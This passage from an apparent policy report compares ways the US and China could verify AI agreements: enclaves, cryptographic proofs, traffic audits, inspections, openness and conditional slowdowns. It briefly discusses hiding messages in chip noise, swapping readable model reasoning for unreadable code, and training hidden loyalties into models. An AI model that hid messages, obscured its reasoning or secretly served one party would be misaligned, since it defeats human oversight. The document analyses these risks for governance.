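A second trial gave the auditor deeper access. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wanted to study what happens inside a model as it answers, which developers rarely let outsiders do. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight AI chips inside secure enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in the result.

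The secure hardware made the tests 33–38% slower, so a ten-hour test would take almost 14 hours at worst. In ordinary use, the slowdown is 5–7%. Most of the difference arose because Pour Demain's inspection software turns off a shortcut that lets AI chips replay a long series of instructions at once. Without the shortcut, the main processor sends many more messages to the AI chips, and the secure hardware encrypts them all. Better software could reduce the delay, and few governments would reject a ten-hour safety test because it took almost four hours longer.

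Security against a hostile state is a much bigger obstacle. The trial put nobody's secrets at risk, because the Chinese company Z.ai publishes GLM-5.1's weights. Harack thinks today's secure hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but warns that it wasn't designed to withstand the great powers. Scher and Thiergart had the same doubt in 2024. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) still finds it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

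China would have to trust chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese ones. The Oxford report adds that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

### Proofs that rely on mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof requires less of this trust in hardware. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *NanoZK* (2026) applies the method to language models, one layer at a time. The verifier sees a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, a question, an answer and the proof, and learns only that some set of weights matching the commitment produces that answer to that question.

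Such a proof would stop a developer from faking its model's answers in a safety test, but it wouldn't show that the test was any good or that the developer had no stronger model elsewhere. Proving every step of a large model's work also takes a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computing needed by having the developer commit to a long list of the values that the model calculates along the way. The verifier picks a few places in the list and rejects the answer if the developer can't produce the matching values. However, the verifier sees the values it picks unless further cryptography hides them.

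Some claims also can't be checked by computer alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an AI system that uses medical records to assess whether an employee is fit for work. A proof could show that the system reached its conclusion from those records, but a doctor might still have to judge whether the conclusion was right. Hacking tests largely avoid this problem because a program can check whether the model broke in. Biology tests may not, because checking whether the model's instructions would work may require an expert or a laboratory test.

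### Proving how a data centre used its chips

A rival that fears a race mostly wants to know what the chips were used for. The Oxford report assumes this will be hard to prove because developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover.

One proposed scheme puts simple devices on a data centre's network connections to produce cryptographic commitments to all the traffic. The two states also build and jointly secure a neutral data centre where neither can see the other's data. When the verifier wants to check a piece of work, the operator sends the real data there. The neutral centre's computers confirm that the data matches the earlier commitment, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the verdict. In another version, security features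 on existing AI chips produce the commitments. States could run both versions at once, so that a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the whole system.

The report estimates that the states could design, build and install network devices in perhaps as little as several months, because the devices can use older types of chip that both sides can check or make together. New features on the AI chips themselves would take several years, and the full system for data centres a few years of serious effort. The table lists what states could verify, according to the report.

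| Type of agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

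Claims about weapons are hard to verify because weapons move around and armies want to keep them secret. The report also rules out relying on spies and satellites alone, because they can't reliably track everything a rival's data centres compute.

A neutral data centre still needs hardware that both sides trust. In decades of talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design for arms control. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore proposes that each side repeat the work on computers that it alone trusts, and that the two sides then compare results.

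*If you can't trust then verify* gives a simplified account of his design. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, copies all the traffic leaving the data centre. One copy goes to a computer belonging to the verifier, which calculates the copy's hash. This computer stays in the building and can send messages only through the operator, who checks each message. The verifier later picks answers to audit. In a sealed room on the site, each side's computer repeats the calculation that produced those answers and checks it against the rules, and only a signed verdict leaves.

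The number of random checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03%.

If traffic is a fair guide to how the operator uses its chips, 0.03% would be about 30 chips in a data centre with 100,000. That is far too few to train a frontier model in secret. But by Scher's figures, many new methods take only a handful of chips to develop, so random audits could rule out a hidden training run more easily than hidden research.

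Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI chips often give slightly different results when they run the same model twice. A cheat could hide messages in those differences and pass them off as noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how operators can record the details needed to reproduce an answer exactly, so that the comparison either passes or fails.

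These audits suit inference, which means running a finished model, because each answer is a separate piece of work. They suit training less well, because thousands of chips work together for long periods and repeating part of a run could tie up the whole data centre.

Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder check that needs no access to code. Inspectors could let chips exchange data freely within groups of perhaps 128 but tightly limit the data entering and leaving each group. The limit would allow enough data through for text answers but too little for the groups to train a large model together efficiently.

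Electricity readings reveal even less than a data cable, but they are also weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a site draws 100 megawatts, and its declared work would use 70 if the chips ran efficiently or 100 if they ran wastefully. The readings can't show whether the extra 30 megawatts went to honest waste or hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies this problem and notes that a meter can't confirm that the declared work took place at all. Repeating the declared work would help with both problems.

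### Which fears a proof would calm

A limit on training runs eases fears of a race but does little to ease fears about safety, because a developer can keep to the limit and never test its models. It is harder to tell which fear a passed test should ease, since a model can pass because it is too weak to do something dangerous or because its safeguards stop it.

| What a state proves | Rival's racing fear | Rival's safety fear | What a pass still reveals |
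|---|---|---|---|
| No declared training run exceeded an agreed size | Falls, if the rival trusts the count of chips | Little change | The state is below the limit |
| A model is below an ability threshold | Falls somewhat | Falls for that danger | How able the model is, to within one threshold |
| A model's safeguards withstood agreed attacks | Little change | Falls for misuse | Very little about ability |
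| A model is below the threshold, or its safeguards withstood the attacks | Little change | Falls for misuse | Almost nothing about ability |

A state that wants to hide its progress could choose the combined claim, which the enclave could check without revealing which half was true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that 90% of models above it have safeguards that hold. Every model below the threshold would pass, as would 90% of those above it, so a pass would lower the rival's 30% estimate only slightly, to about 28%. A direct test of ability would reveal whether the model had crossed the threshold.

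If the model fails, though, the rival learns both that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards don't work. A pass doesn't reassure a rival whose main worry is the race, because the combined claim hides whether the model is dangerous, which is what that rival most wants to know.

### What repeated answers reveal about pace

Most agreements would need regular proofs, and a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal how fast a developer is moving. Suppose a developer proves on the first of every month whether its best model can do tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and whether it can do tasks that take 16. The developer reaches the first threshold on March 10 and the second on September 10. The rival sees the answers change on April 1 and October 1, so it knows that doubling the task length took between five and seven months.

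If the developer reported only on January 1 and July 1, the rival would know that the first crossing came between January and June and the second between July and December. As far as the rival could tell, the doubling could have taken anything from a few days to almost a year. But the rival would learn of the March crossing nearly four months late. Daley objects to this kind of delay because news that arrives after a developer has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning.

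Broad bands also hide acceleration. Suppose a model's limit rises from eight hours to 16 in ten months, to 32 in another five, and to 64 in another three. A rival would see the developer speeding up if there were a threshold at each doubling. If the only thresholds were at eight and 64 hours, it would see three doublings in 18 months and might conclude that each took about six. Broad bands therefore protect the developer's secrets by hiding what a rival worried about automated AI research most wants to detect. A rival that later learned the true pace might well feel cheated, even though every answer was correct.

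How much the answers reveal also depends on who chooses the questions. If a rival could name a new threshold each time, it could halve the range of possible scores with every answer, and seven answers would place a score between 0 and 100 to within one point. With one threshold fixed in advance, 12 monthly answers can form only 13 patterns, compared with 4,096 for 12 unrelated answers, because the developer either crosses the threshold in one of the 12 months or doesn't cross it at all.

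Testing on fixed dates helps protect a developer's secrets even when every model passes. If the developer ran a test whenever it finished a model, a rival could tell from the dates how often it finished one. A single answer each quarter covering every model in use would hide this, but the developer would have to report on time every quarter, since the rival would also learn something from a missed report.

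*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem when AI systems argue a question in front of a judge. Even accurate transcripts can gradually reveal a lot of hidden information, and so can a debate that one side breaks off. Shorter exchanges and less precise reports might reveal less, but someone would have to check separately that each change still allowed correct decisions.

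Daley's standard of filterability covers this gradual leakage. He wants a technical body to measure what each monitoring method reveals after repeated questions and when a rival combines the answers with other data. He also wants limits on how long monitors keep data, and a way for the inspected side to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. An enclave that releases one word does well by this standard on a single test, but may not do as well over a year of tests. Cankaya's design lets the operator see everything that leaves the building, so the operator can check what the monitors pass on but not what the rival can infer from it.

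Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He doesn't think this shows that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state, and he considers some leakage unavoidable. Chip outages, for example, could reveal how reliable a country's computing supply is, and no agreement can stop intelligence agencies from combining what they learn with other information.

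### What a pass can't settle

Every design here proves a claim about computers or models that a state has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the device for recording network traffic, does not cover undeclared computers. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to find, so they would mainly track AI chips, starting at the few factories that make them. This would still miss any chips that a state had hidden before tracking began.

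A proof that covers only declared sites does little to reassure a rival that worries about secret projects. If the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the other state has a hidden laboratory, a perfect record at the declared sites should leave that estimate at about 20%, because a state with a hidden laboratory would make sure its declared sites passed.

Proofs also lose value as AI changes. A limit on the size of training runs works only while size is a good guide to ability. Better algorithms weaken that link. Daley notes that reasoning models do too, because they can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Tests also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was still at an early stage. An enclave can prove that a model passed last year's test, but the two governments would have to negotiate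 a new one, and each might suspect the other of choosing tasks that favoured its own models.

Even a good system will sometimes give a false alarm. With 10,000 audits a day and one technical error in every 100,000, the verifier would see a false violation about every ten days. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every bug as cheating, but that a state could cheat with little fear if both sides dismissed anomalies as bugs. It proposes first testing the system for typical errors and agreeing on a procedure in which the operator reveals more at each stage until the cause is clear. An honest state with faulty equipment could therefore have to reveal to its rival much of what the system was supposed to protect.

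More hardware checks would make a pass more convincing, but they require people on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring for deception, and taking sample chips apart. The framework describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A minister who receives the result "pass" can't check the mathematics and has to rely on experts, who will want to know who built the system. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification. The same list of recommendations includes tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese experts would have good reason to distrust a data centre built under that programme, however well it worked, unless Chinese engineers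 had helped to design it and could inspect it at any time.

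## Opening AI research or slowing down together

Inspections and proofs protect each side's secrets while both keep racing. The United States and China could instead change the race by publishing most of their research or by slowing down under a shared limit. Publishing would leave them fewer secrets to protect, and under a shared limit neither would have to guess why the other was holding a model back.

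### Four levels of openness

The AI 2040 project, which combines a scenario of the coming years with policy proposals, has an unusually detailed plan for openness. Its preferred path is a deal in which the United States and China keep developing AI, but more slowly and under joint monitoring. Each government must be able to check how the other uses its computing power, without having to trust it. The deal must also protect model weights from foreign spies and keep frontier models available to the public.

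The planners consider direct use of a model perhaps the most important form of transparency, and much more informative than evaluation results. Evaluations cover only the questions that testers thought of, while people who use a model can try their own. A rival government that can use the same model as everyone else also has less reason to suspect hoarding.

The plan has four options:

- Under total research transparency, almost all code, methods, experiments and training runs become public immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details stay inside the data centres.
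- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Researchers can come and go, but reports can leave only if both governments approve them.
- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Finished weights can go to the data centres that serve customers, but the methods behind them stay secret.
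- Under a shutdown, large-scale AI research stops. Governments enforce this with chip declarations and physical inspections, so they don't need to see each other's code.

The planners recommend total research transparency. Nobody could view the weights directly, but anyone could request other material or buy computing time to experiment on unfinished models. Only about one megabyte of data a second could leave a research site, and the public would have free access to a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a thief would need about 12 days to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights, even if they used the whole connection and hid the weights in innocent-looking files.

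| Option | Share of new methods that leaks | Share of all progress a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

These are rough guesses by the planners, who say they aren't security experts. For the middle column, they assume that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from the computing power that goes into the weights. With total transparency, 67% of the progress from methods and data would leak, along with 10% of the progress from computing power, or about 38% of the total.

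Moving from filtered to total transparency therefore gives a secret project another 14 percentage points of progress and the public another 50 points of safety information. The planners accept this tradeoff because they worry more about badly designed rules than about secret projects. One of them estimates the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude cap on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown.

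### What openness would do to each fear

AI companies compete partly through secret methods. If competitors could copy a new method the day it was discovered, a company would gain less by rushing to find it. For example, many models now write out their reasoning in words, which helps people notice when a model plans something harmful. A company might be tempted to replace the words with a more efficient code that people can't read. If everyone could see and copy the change, the company would lose a safeguard and gain no lasting advantage.

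Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. Chinese experts, for example, could check the training records of an American model for signs that it would secretly serve Washington. Outside experts could examine safety claims without relying on a redacted report, and anyone trying to cheat couldn't predict which records they would analyse.

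But publishing methods wouldn't equalise computing power. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio to well over 100. If both countries had the same methods, their relative positions would depend largely on chips, and Beijing would still fear American dominance.

A related danger is that both countries would keep adding chips during the deal and could race faster if it collapsed. AI 2040 proposes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country would be unable to defend its new data centres against the other, so it would destroy them if the deal failed. Neither government seems likely to pay for this.

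The most serious objection to openness is that it can't be reversed. The planners think an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If it collapsed, every government and criminal group would still have the methods published by then. The planners reply that the deal would slow the discovery of new methods, and that a secret project would be short of chips. They estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. One of them still sees a risk of around 20% that a secret project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the deal's members to respond.

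Openness would also help laggards catch up. The planners want this because they fear one company or country gaining too much power, but they expect leading companies and much of the US government to object. Companies would have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could copy, so the plan includes public subsidies. Companies might also avoid tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results.

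Publishing everything could reveal that the race is close, which may tempt both sides to cut corners. Under the plan, each side would quickly see if the other cut corners and could respond. Openness without enforceable limits would be more dangerous, because both countries would have the same methods and could still gain by rushing.

### Human inspectors or new hardware

A joint slowdown requires less publication, but each side still has to know the other is complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could check compliance today. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies and could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information. Inspectors could use it to enforce limits on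 how long AI agents work alone, how much computing power a company uses to run its own models, and which skills it trains those models to have.

The inspectors would learn many trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a rival could steal most of them anyway by bribing staff or hacking networks. IFP agrees that companies can't currently stop capable states from stealing model weights. But a spy has to find useful secrets and get them out without being noticed, while an inspector could read everything in context and ask the staff to explain it. AI Frontiers' argument also weakens as companies improve their security.

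The commentary compares the scheme to American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads, but inspectors would learn far more from a laboratory's work logs than from a warhead count.

IFP considers technical verification far from ready and notes that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. It thinks a reliable deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or shutdowns of data centres, so "pacing" AI could end up meaning a pause. To speed up the work, it proposes a contest in which each team runs a small AI data centre under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Unlike cooperative trials, this would test verification tools against people trying to defeat them.

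The two proposals agree that intrusive inspection could work now and differ mainly over whether governments should wait for something better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines both approaches. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to AI chips, and tamper-resistant features on the chips would later let them visit less often. Governments would also have to track down existing chips, because each would suspect the other of leaving some out of a voluntary declaration.

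The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This is a strict limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

The draft also cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence, whereas total research transparency would make that research public. A government would have to decide whether it is safer to share new methods with everyone or to prevent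 their discovery.

### Why a shared limit looks less suspicious

A rival has little reason to suspect a hidden motive for a delay under a shared limit, as with a delay under any rule announced beforehand. Inspectors can also check whether the developer's researchers are using the model during the delay.

Restraint is also easier to believe when both states stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington would give up its lead and look for a hidden motive. They would have less reason for suspicion if China had to stop as well.

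Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma instead. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, because a race could lead to war, loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

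In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak monitoring could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

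That result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If it is 9 instead of 2, holding back is the better choice only for a state that is more than 50% sure its rival will do the same. If it is 10 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however sure the state is. President Trump seems to put the payoff high. He has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Better monitoring would do little to persuade a leader who believes that his country can win the race and control the result.

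### The view from second place

A country that is behind may see a slowdown as a way to keep it behind. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave Beijing good reason to think so by calling for worldwide pacing while also urging Washington to keep advanced chips from China. ABC News reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Asked about the calls to slow down, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

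Chinese commentators made the accusation more directly. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming advantage. The Global Times published both remarks, so they are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its officials privately believe.

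Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, gave a different reason at a Hong Kong forum on December 2. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. A promise to share the benefits of a slowdown wouldn't fully address his objection, which is to the delay itself.

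Chinese officials haven't rejected every limit. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published his own list of six main AI risks, including threats to the political regime. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, later said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", though he may have meant something much weaker than a slowdown.

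Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder how it could cooperate on safety while Washington restricted China's computing power: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" No American proposal for a slowdown includes a good answer yet.

Many American politicians fear that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its advantage over China, according to Qi. Amodei called the possibility that China wouldn't slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that when Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

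### Who loses depends on the limit

The Chinese and American objections can both be right, because they apply to different kinds of limit. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed, China would need 16 months to reach today's American level, and the United States would stay just as far ahead in ability. If they instead agreed not to go beyond today's American level, the United States would have to stop immediately, while China could continue for eight months and catch up.

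A ceiling of this kind is the best reply to the charge of containment because it binds the leading country first. But Johnson and Trump say they don't want one. It would be easier to persuade Washington to accept an equal cut in speed, but much harder to persuade Beijing.

The draft agreement would ban new training above its limit but let people keep using current AI. A country that had better models at signing could therefore keep using them, while countries behind it couldn't legally train equivalent ones. The published version still says the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", presumably because the United States could no longer extend it. It also suggests attracting other members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would probably want more, such as guaranteed use of the best existing American models.

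Sharing benefits also has limits. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader far enough ahead no longer gains from sharing technology. Washington could instead allow more chip sales to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. This would begin to answer Lee's question and bring more of China's computing power under monitoring. But if the deal collapsed, China would keep the chips. AI 2040 calls such stockpiles "dry tinder" because they would make a resumed race faster.

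### Slowing down only after a warning sign

Openness and a joint halt both require governments to give something up now because of a danger that many officials doubt. Conditional pacing postpones that sacrifice. Governments and companies agree in advance what would count as too dangerous and how they would respond, then continue developing AI until they reach that point.

The idea gained support from the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

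In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, define pacing or specify what should trigger it.

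IFP proposed a rule to fill both gaps. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from that research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand AI's effects. Companies could keep earning money during a slowdown, and the rule would impose little burden if nobody reached a threshold. IFP doesn't argue that today's level of automation justifies using it.

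This kind of pacing might not slow AI much, and IFP says development could still be much faster than today. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and cuts that to 30% after crossing a threshold. If AI has meanwhile tripled the progress the company gets from each research chip, its research will still advance 1.5 times as fast as it did originally. That wouldn't do much to reassure a rival that fears a runaway lead.

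The rival would also have to check that the chips had moved. A chatbot answering a customer and an AI agent designing an experiment can be the same model running on the same kind of chip, so inspectors might have to read users' requests to tell them apart.

The leader would reach a fixed threshold first, so the limit would bind it first. That should appeal to Beijing, but other parts of the proposal won't. Seven of its 23 recommendations aim to extend the American lead, which IFP thinks could exceed two years in the best case, and another calls for more spying on Chinese AI development. Extending the lead makes sense for Washington, because a country two years ahead can move resources into safety without being overtaken. But the proposal would look to Chinese readers like the slowdown Ma described, in which the United States first makes sure that nobody can catch it.

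IFP also wants the US–China dialogue to develop common guidelines for automated research and discuss how to verify them. Companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, so there is a precedent. The two governments could start by agreeing on thresholds, but they would learn more about each other's intentions by seeing whether the leading country slowed down after crossing one.

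### How the designs compare

The table gives each design rough scores, based on judgement, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), assuming that both governments join and keep to the deal. A high score is desirable for calming fears but not for exposing secrets. The AI 2040 shutdown and the draft agreement are similar enough to share a row.

| Design | Calms racing fear | Calms safety fear | Secrets exposed | Readiness |
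|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 2: methods are shared, but chips still matter | 3: outsiders can check almost everything | 3: nearly all methods, to everyone | Low: needs new secure data centres, and leading companies would resist |
| Filtered transparency | 2: auditors can see the research | 2: the public sees only approved reports | 2: many methods leak through staff | Low: needs guarded research sites |
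| Algorithmic security | 1: officials must rely on auditors they can barely contact | 1: outsiders can't check the auditors' judgement | 1: few methods leak | Very low: researchers would have to live in isolation |
| Whole-lab inspection | 2: hidden sites remain a worry | 2: inspectors can enforce detailed limits | 3: nearly everything, to the rival | High technically, low politically |
| Draft agreement or shutdown | 3: nobody may advance, though hidden chips remain a worry | 3: dangerous training and research stop | 2: chip locations and some research | Inspections could start soon, but political support is missing |
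| Slowdown checked by new hardware | 2: strong at declared sites | 2: depends on what the limits cover | 1: mostly whether each side complies | Low: needs several years of work |
| Conditional pacing | 1: research may still speed up | 2: more resources go to safety after a warning sign | 1 at first, more after a company crosses a threshold | Medium: talks on thresholds could start now, but verification isn't ready |
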